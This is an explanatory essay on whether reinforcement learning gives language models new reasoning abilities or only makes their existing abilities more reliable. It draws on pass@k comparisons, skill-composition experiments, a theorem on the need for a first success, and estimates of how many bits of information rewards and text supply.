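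Byrnes's test for a new concept was whether experts need weeks to absorb it, and they did here. Some of that time was due to the writing, which Moshkovitz found almost impossible to follow without AI help. Human mathematicians were also getting close to a proof. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two students had proved a weaker result, again with a new code. They published it on 14 September. The model is unlikely to have taken the idea from them, because rumours of OpenAI's proof had reached Minzer three days earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). I think this is good evidence that current models can invent a technique, and it makes what Byrnes had heard from mathematicians by March out of date.

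VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, is about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, more than six billion for a 13-by-13 table. There are fast methods for computing the determinant, but if the conjecture is true, no method using only additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

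An internal Claude model found one proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI published another about six hours later, and РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two differ in approach. The fact that two companies' models found proofs separately suggests that the result did not depend on one lucky run or one unusual training method.

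Progress on the permanent was quick. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that any formula for the permanent of an n-by-n table must have size at least about n⁴/log n. By late November, the models had ruled out formulas of any polynomial size. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* says that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. If the models developed that framework themselves and then built on it, they did something close to what Byrnes thought imitation could not do. Mathematicians had only begun to study the proofs when these reports appeared, so it is too early to say how much of the framework is new.

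A major theorem can be new even if the method behind it is in the training data. According to Scientific American, the AI proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used an approach called forcing that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

### What developers have disclosed

All these models learned from text first, so none of the proofs is evidence for reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI has said that reinforcement learning was important to its 2025 olympiad model. It has published much less about the models behind the 2026 proofs, and most of what it has published concerns how they were used, not how they were trained:

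| Result | What is public |
|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI did not build it for open problems |
| Ten results, August | An early version of Astra found the solutions, using tokens worth about $2,000 in total |
| Navier–Stokes, September | A large swarm of agents, with computing that reportedly cost millions of dollars |
| 372 groups of results, October | About 4,000 problems tried, with the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result |
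| VP ≠ VNP, November | An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof |

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every October result came from one agent answering one prompt, so these results did not require an evolving population of candidates at the time of answering. Systems that evolve programs with the help of a language model have also made mathematical discoveries. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI's model succeeded on about one in eleven, so successes were not rare in the finished model's output.

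To credit reinforcement learning, we would need to know how rare the proofs were in the base model's output, and none of this evidence shows that. OpenAI also said in September that a model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The statement does not specify whether the problems were among the model's training tasks. If they were, reinforcement learning may have searched for those particular proofs, but if they were only a test, the model must have applied what it learned from other problems.

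The independent mathematicians who advise OpenAI have asked companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used for each result. Those details would help people judge and reproduce a proof, but they would not show how much each training stage contributed. Software from outside companies can also obscure the model's contribution. In November, a startup used its own research software and an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with a colleague, doesn't know how much the software contributed.

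Even a full description of the stages might not be enough, because the text that models learn from is no longer all written by humans. The experiment by Hassid and colleagues shows that a model can pick up the products of reinforcement learning through imitation. A base model from 2026 may have been trained on much reasoning written by earlier models. If so, some of what it can do before its own reinforcement learning came from theirs.

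The proofs show that a model which starts from human text can produce results people didn't already know, but not whether imitating human text alone would have been enough to find them. A developer could test that by giving the base model the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computing, using Lean to check its attempts, and counting how many it solves.

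## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Researchers have run tests of this kind on smaller models since at least 2024. They give the same problems to a base model and to the same model after reinforcement learning, let each make up to about a thousand attempts per problem, and compare pass@k. The base model should catch up as k grows if training only made existing abilities reliable, but should stay behind if training added abilities.

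### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests. For mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion) with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The training rewarded only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues also made similar comparisons for programming and for geometry problems with diagrams.

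With a single attempt, the trained models were well ahead. But the base models gained more from extra attempts, and on every mathematics benchmark they overtook the trained models within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and geometry.

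To follow the change during training, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each.

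Training can raise pass@1 (the chance of solving a problem in one attempt) while lowering pass@256 (the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts), because it shifts probability among the model's possible answers. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90%, but the changes that help with A lower B to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51% because the model now rarely solves B, even in 256 attempts.

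The loss is clearer in long runs than in short ones. After 150 steps, models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256 for the same 821 problems, and three of them were slightly above the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, the GRPO model was a percentage point ahead of the base model at 150 steps and a point behind at 450.

Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

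They suspect the base model is the cause. It makes exploration possible, since random tokens would almost never earn a reward among so many possible answers. But nearly all the attempts that training can reward come from what the model already tends to write. Making the trained model's output more random recovered only a little of the lost reach, and raising the number of attempts per prompt from 8 to 32 also helped slightly.

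Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. After the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math was fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, it scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. So the small model was able to learn more, but its own attempts did not contain what it needed to learn. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained with it, and the small model may have been copying the results of that training.

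### Two tests from 2026

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved 60% of them within 4 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

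They also examined what had changed inside a related model. Short training had mostly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around an answer. When they added these features to the untrained model by hand, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached with reinforcement learning. Part of an early gain in pass@1 can therefore come from writing answers in a form the grader accepts.

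Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 and the trained one 19. That difference could easily be chance. More importantly, the trained model solved none of the ten problems the original had failed to solve.

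This is weak evidence about what good training can do, though. The original model already had a reasoning mode, and the same training run cut its AIME score in that mode from 46% to 22%. A recipe that damages a model so badly is unlikely to give it new abilities. Verma cancelled a longer run because of the result, so the effect of more training is also unknown.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models guess better than that because they can often estimate the answer's size. At large k, the base model may therefore match the model trained with reinforcement learning by guessing, without solving the problems.

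In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained with reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used a small language model to judge each one several times, and manually checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

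On ordinary pass@k the curves crossed, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, because the base model also soon found correct solutions, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

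They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 10% of the time. In a large group of attempts, GRPO then gives correct reasoning an average weight of about +1.5 and flawed reasoning about −0.4. Training therefore favours the kind of reasoning that more often leads to right answers. But in their own training run, the model came to answer most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, and many of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

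Guessing doesn't explain all of the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where unit tests are very hard to pass by luck. They also checked the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems by hand, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly. On the hardest AIME problems, they could confirm valid reasoning for 5 of 7. The two papers disagree most about AIME, where Yue and colleagues rely on this handful of problems and the other paper relies on a language model to judge which solutions are rigorous. The language model may mark down the base model's untidy writing more than a mathematician would.

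Even if the judge is right, the objection mostly narrows the earlier conclusion rather than overturning it. A lead over the base model at 1,024 attempts means correct reasoning was rare in the base model's output on those problems. We can't tell from that lead whether the base model lacked the reasoning or would have produced it in the next few thousand attempts.

### Longer and larger training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier experiments had trained too briefly and on too narrow a range of tasks. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), trains for more steps on a broad mixture of tasks. The training penalises the model for straying from a copy of itself, called the reference model, which ProRL periodically resets. They reported that this expanded what the model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but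 also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

More training steps alone are evidently not enough to add abilities, since pass@256 kept falling in the 450-step run on competition problems. However, Du and colleagues found that 2,000 further steps, starting from an apparent plateau, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% regardless of format. They consider this a modest gain in reasoning, but they measured accuracy on single attempts, so the gain could still come from greater reliability.

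*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters, and tracked pass@1,024 during training. Pass@1,024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This suggests that a training run can first increase the number of problems a model can solve and then make it solve them more reliably. Whether the first phase adds new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined, because the paper attributes that phase to patterns that had been dormant since pretraining.

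An average score can also hide gains on some problems when losses on others cancel them out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that during training the model became able to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so overall pass@256 did not show the gain. If this is the usual pattern, stopping training earlier or preserving the variety of a model's answers could keep more of what it learns.

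But some of those gains may be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256. It would then have a 63% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts, without further training. A fair count of the gains therefore requires comparing them with what the base model newly solves in a second set of attempts.

The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. Using controlled tasks, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Ordinary mathematics and programming don't meet the first condition because pretraining covers them heavily, and these are the subjects where the base model usually catches up.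 Experiments that report new abilities mostly use invented tasks.

### Combining known skills

Several of those experiments test whether a model that has two skills can learn to use them together. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but left combinations such as f(g(x)) out of that training. If f doubles a number and g adds three, the model has to work out that g(5) is 8, then double that to get 16. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine functions, and this ability carried over to new settings.

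This result matters for the larger argument because many abilities that people call new are new combinations of existing ones. But other teams have had mixed success reproducing it.

In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy above 69% on each. The model still almost always failed problems that needed two of the skills at once, though it managed some combinations when the skills were closely related. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

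A model in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) did much better. It learned to write simulation programs with features such as gravity or a moving box, and after reinforcement learning it solved 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations of features, up from almost none. It still scored close to zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion. In both papers, models struggled with problems that needed a new kind of solution, but the results on combinations differ.

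*Select and Improve* (2026) shows that the benefit of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on a few earlier training examples. Its problems are chains of calculations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round, and each calculation uses the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements when supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two parts. It brought no improvement when fine-tuning had taught only the separate calculations. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that their model sometimes combined functions correctly by chance at the start, so there were correct answers to reward.

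Once a model can combine a little, the ability does extend. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first supplied a number for the second. Compared with training on the original problems, training on these pairs greatly improved accuracy on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
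| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These are averages over eight attempts, and every model already solved many of the chains, so the figures mostly show better reliability on a longer task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the skills separately may not teach a model to combine them.

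How well a model does after reinforcement learning also depends on the shape of the solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 36, one answer is (5 + 7) × 3. After reinforcement learning, their model could solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on, and it used arrangements of brackets not seen in training. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and it remained weak on right-nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)). A single pass@k score would not show these differences, because it measures only whether the model reached the target.

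### The base-model barrier

Reinforcement learning needs a first success, and a theorem by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) shows how hard that can be to get. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* studies a simplified language model that writes an answer of N steps, choosing one of c options at each step. Every prompt has exactly one correct answer. Training changes only the last layer, so the network's internal features stay fixed. The paper also assumes that some setting of that layer scores the correct option above the others by at least a margin γ at every step.

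The first result is for prompts where the base model already has a reasonable chance of success. Let α be the probability it gives to the correct answer, and ε the error rate that the trainer will accept. A version of policy gradient then needs a number of reward queries, meaning attempts that it submits for scoring, that grows like

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

apart from logarithmic factors. The term 1/α is the average number of attempts needed for a first success, as in the three-answer puzzle.

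If the base model does no better than chance, α is 1/c^N, and the number of queries can grow as fast as c^N. With 10 options per step and 20 steps, c^N is 10²⁰, and that many queries would take about three million years at a million per second.

Rewarding each step greatly reduces the number of tries needed. Suppose a checker reports after every step whether the answer is correct so far. The model can then try options for the first step until one passes, keep it, and go on to the second. With 10 options per step, that takes about 10 tries per step, or 200 for all 20 steps. With a single score at the end, the model must get every step right in the same attempt, so the chances of getting each step right multiply together, and an attempt with 19 correct steps earns the same zero as one with none.

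A base model that is better than chance makes both methods cheaper, as these figures for a 20-step answer show:

| Chance of the right option at each step | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average tries, one score at the end | Average tries, a score at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 22 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about 1 million | 40 |
| 10% (random) | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 200 |

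The figures leave out γ and the logarithmic factors. In the first row, scoring each step has no advantage because complete answers succeed often enough. In the second row, it reduces the number of tries from a million to 40.

A similar result holds for a whole set of prompts. Suppose the base model has a fair chance of answering 90% of them correctly and practically no chance on the rest. Reinforcement learning can bring the error rate down to about 10% with a moderate number of queries, but going much lower may take exponentially many. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that scores only finished answers can avoid this. A better pretraining method can't avoid it either, unless it uses enough worked examples to learn the task without reinforcement.

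An experiment tested this on an artificial task with 128 steps and 32 options at each step. For 4 of the 32 groups of prompts, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. Training with a score only at the end of each attempt made no progress on those four groups after 4,000 training steps of 1,024 attempts each. Training with a score at each step of the task improved the model's results on them.

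They also compared the released Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers per problem from each model. Qwen3-8B had higher success rates across most of the difficulty range, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. However, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would usually fail all 64 attempts, so these failures don't show that the true success rate is zero.

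The theorem describes worst cases, and real training can be easier. Most problems have many correct solutions, which raises α. A real network also changes its internal features as it learns, so practice on one task can help with another. In the earlier coding example, practice on short changes made it possible to learn longer ones. The theorem allows for this kind of progress but shows that it isn't guaranteed, and that without it, learning can require an infeasible amount of training.

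Good step rewards are also hard to obtain. The checker in the theorem detects whether a partial answer is still on track to become the correct one. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

A teacher can supply the missing first success instead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sampled heavily to find problems near the limit of the model's ability, gave teacher guidance on a small number of them so that some attempts would succeed, and then applied reinforcement learning. This improved pass@256 more consistently than plain reinforcement learning, though part of the improvement came from the teacher's guidance.

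### Whole solutions and separate skills

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can do beforehand, so the question has no single answer. The two things to measure are how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, and how well it carries out each component skill when told which one to use.

If a model has the skills and sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning should amplify those solutions, with most of the gain at small k. Qu places the crossing curves in this category. If the model has the skills but almost never uses them together, the obstacle is combining them, as in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs more examples before rewards can help.

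To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G, and the models received the reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

The models differed in their supervised training before reinforcement learning. Some learned only F and others learned both operations. Some of each then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. All of them got the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after, with the later figure averaged over three runs:

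| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

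The three models that had learned both operations separately could carry out either one almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning none of them solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, reached 48%, apparently because it already had a few successes to learn from. According to its training logs, before reinforcement learning began it had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems set aside for that training at least once in 64 attempts at each.

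A hundred combined examples were enough for the other two models to start improving, and their gains went beyond reliability. Pass@64 for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 18% to 48%, so reinforcement learning let it solve many problems that it had previously failed to solve in 64 attempts. Once the model had succeeded occasionally, reinforcement learning at this scale extended what it could do.

The models that had seen G only inside combined examples are a puzzle for the theory. After 300 such examples, they still failed almost completely at G alone, yet they used it correctly in some full solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Doing well on the separate skills was therefore not enough for success and, by this measure, not necessary either. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the skills predicts anything that occasional full solutions don't. The models are also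 tiny, and the task has two known components, while a mathematical proof can break down into steps in many ways.

For real tasks, Qu suggests giving a base model the first few steps of a known solution and measuring how often it can finish. A developer could try this with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the base model can complete the argument once it has the new error-correcting code, but never comes up with the code on its own, then the code had to come from later training or search.

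## How much a model learns per unit of compute from rewards and from text

Even when a model can succeed at a task, learning it from rewards may take a lot of compute, because a long attempt often produces only a pass or a fail. Text gives the model something to learn from at every token. Several writers have tried to measure this difference in bits.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, finding out that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so an event with a one-in-eight chance gives three bits.

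### Bits per token and bits per rollout

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared how much models learn per unit of compute from rewards and from text in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens. Each token of text gives about 16 bits of information to an untrained model that treats them all as equally likely. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the average falls to about 11 bits. Later in pretraining, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that the model gets about 3 bits per token for most of the run.

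As a check, Ord compared GPT-4's size with its training data. A trillion parameters at about 30 bits each can store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the model trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which again gives 3 bits per token. The check is fairly weak because it measures how much the parameters could store, not how much the model learned.

A pass/fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per rollout, and reasoning models generate long rollouts. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Agents use far more. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 generated about a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which it completed about half the time.

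| Source of the signal | Bits per token | Text's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Text, for most of pretraining | about 3 | |
| Pass/fail reward, 10,000-token rollout | at most 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Pass/fail reward, million-token rollout | at most 0.000001 | 3 million times |

Ord's headline range is lower, at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. He doesn't derive the lower end, which at 3 bits per token would correspond to rollouts of about 330 tokens, but he says that training starts with shorter rollouts, where the gap is smaller.

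The figure of 3 bits also overstates what a model can learn from text, because part of it is noise that no model can learn to predict, such as the word after "Bob's favorite color is", an example from Dwarkesh Patel. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, this unlearnable part is about 2.4 bits per token, and the law predicts a total loss of about 2.8 bits for their 70-billion-parameter model. That leaves less than 0.4 bits to learn from each token, which would reduce text's advantage over a 10,000-token rollout from a factor of 30,000 to less than 4,000.

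### Compute and chip time per bit

Rollouts also require more compute per token. For the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, training on a token of text takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, while generating a 10,000-token rollout and training on it takes 8 × 10¹⁴. At Ord's 3 bits per token, learning from text takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per bit and learning from the reward takes at least 8 × 10¹⁴, which is at least 40,000 times as much.

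The gap in chip time is probably even wider. When a model trains on existing text, the chip can process all the tokens of a passage together. When it generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again at every step and spends much of its time waiting for them.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. To estimate what AI companies spend on training, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. They did not measure these ranges, and their appendix gives a lower one for reinforcement learning, 1–10%. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, reinforcement learning needs about twice as much chip time as pretraining or supervised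 fine-tuning for the same number of operations, or about seven times as much using the appendix's range.

An H800 chip in their estimate, running at 10% utilisation, would take about 8 seconds to generate and train on our 10,000-token rollout. In the same time, at 23% utilisation, it could pretrain on about 30,000 tokens. By Ord's count, those tokens hold around 90,000 bits, while the rollout's reward holds at most one bit.

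### The pass rate

A reward gives a full bit only if the model passes half the time. Patel worked out in 2025 what happens at other pass rates. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token and the model gives the right one with probability p. If someone tells the model the right answer, it learns −log₂ p bits. If it guesses and finds out only whether it was right, it learns on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

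An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of 1/100,000. Showing it the right token gives it 16.6 bits of information. A reward for a correct guess would also give it 16.6 bits, but the model guesses correctly only once in 100,000 tries on average, and an almost certain failure gives it almost no information. Rewards therefore give it an average of 0.00018 bits per try.

| Pass rate | Bits from the right answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
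|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The reward can't give more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether a guess was correct. The last row seems to show otherwise because the middle column measures the surprise at one particular answer, while the right-hand column averages over success and failure.

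Patel argues that the table still overstates how much a model learns from rewards. He infers from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. Going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 100% takes five such improvements, and during the first three the reward gives less than a tenth of a bit per attempt.

Low pass rates also make training erratic. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of including a success, and when it does, a single attempt determines the whole update. This is the 1/α difficulty from the theorem about the base model.

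Epoch AI's interviewees wanted pass rates of at least 2–3%, at which an attempt gives 0.14 to 0.19 bits of information. A game of self-play between equally strong players gives close to one bit.

### A few bits about the right thing

The AI researcher Beren Millidge long accepted this reasoning but could not reconcile it with the results. He wrote in July 2026 that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in hundreds or thousands of steps. Ten steps are sometimes enough for a clear gain, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

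The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) describes how the Qwen team applied reinforcement learning to its largest model using 3,995 problems. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.

Counting steps understates how much compute reinforcement learning uses. If each step used 2,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, for example, ten steps would take 200 million tokens. But that is still only about 1/180,000 of the 36 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen3, so the puzzle remains.

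Millidge's explanation is that a reward gives the model very little information, but all of it concerns whether the attempt worked. Pretraining gives the model far more information about which token comes next, but most of it has little to do with completing any particular task, so the useful signal has to compete with everything else the model is learning to predict.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment that fits this explanation. The company had Qwen3-32B answer a set of prompts, then fine-tuned it on those answers. On average, the answers contained nothing new for the model to learn, because it had written them itself. Yet it became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This is probably because any limited batch of answers differs by chance from the model's average output, and the model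 learned those differences.

Millidge also argues against counting bits per token by noting that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. This argument is less convincing because the model wrote those tokens itself, so all it can learn from them about the task is that the attempt passed. Both methods get their information from the grader, and policy gradients can also use the failures.

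### Thirteen parameters

If a whole run of reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a small number of trainable parameters should be able to store them. This prediction from the information argument has held up well. *sft v rl* (2025) reports a calculation by John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab that pass/fail rewards for 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

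Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, far more than those bits require. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that small LoRAs matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

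W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ) Vᵀ

The matrices U, S and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, and different parts of the network can share them, so the total number of trained values can be as low as one.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the set. With only 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes), the model scored 91% on the test problems after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, it scored 95% with GRPO and 84% with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning needed at least a million parameters to perform best.

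How much the 13 numbers added is less clear. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text, but their table has 88.2% for this model and 76% for a smaller one. If the table is right, reinforcement learning added about 3 points on GSM8K instead of 15, and the small supervised updates made the model worse. The same table also covers models that trained on harder problems, and there the gains are larger:

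| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training only thirteen numbers gave about two-thirds of the average gain from full training. The first and last rows come from another team's evaluation, so the comparison may not be exact.

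This is good evidence for Millidge's view. The GSM8K run involved 90,000 attempts, which could supply up to 90,000 bits, but the trained parameters can hold only 208 bits. A few hundred bits were enough for a large improvement, so the number of bits a method delivers is a poor predictor of how much the model improves.

A method for solving competition problems could not fit into 26 bytes of trained parameters, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the model's style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. All the tests were in mathematics, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters to reach the same performance.

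A behaviour that is further from what the model already does would presumably take more bits, and reinforcement learning can supply more than 208. Suppose a developer used as much compute on 10,000-token rollouts as on pretraining our 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. That would be enough for 75 million rollouts, which could supply up to 75 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. This is very little compared with the text, but about 360,000 times what the 13 numbers can hold. Millidge still thinks learning a language this way would be hopeless, and that reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already brought them close to the behaviour developers want.

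Ord had allowed for much of this. He warned that his figures are upper limits, that a model may not learn everything a signal contains, and that some information is much more valuable than the rest. For example, knowing whether it completed a task is nearly always more useful to a model than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

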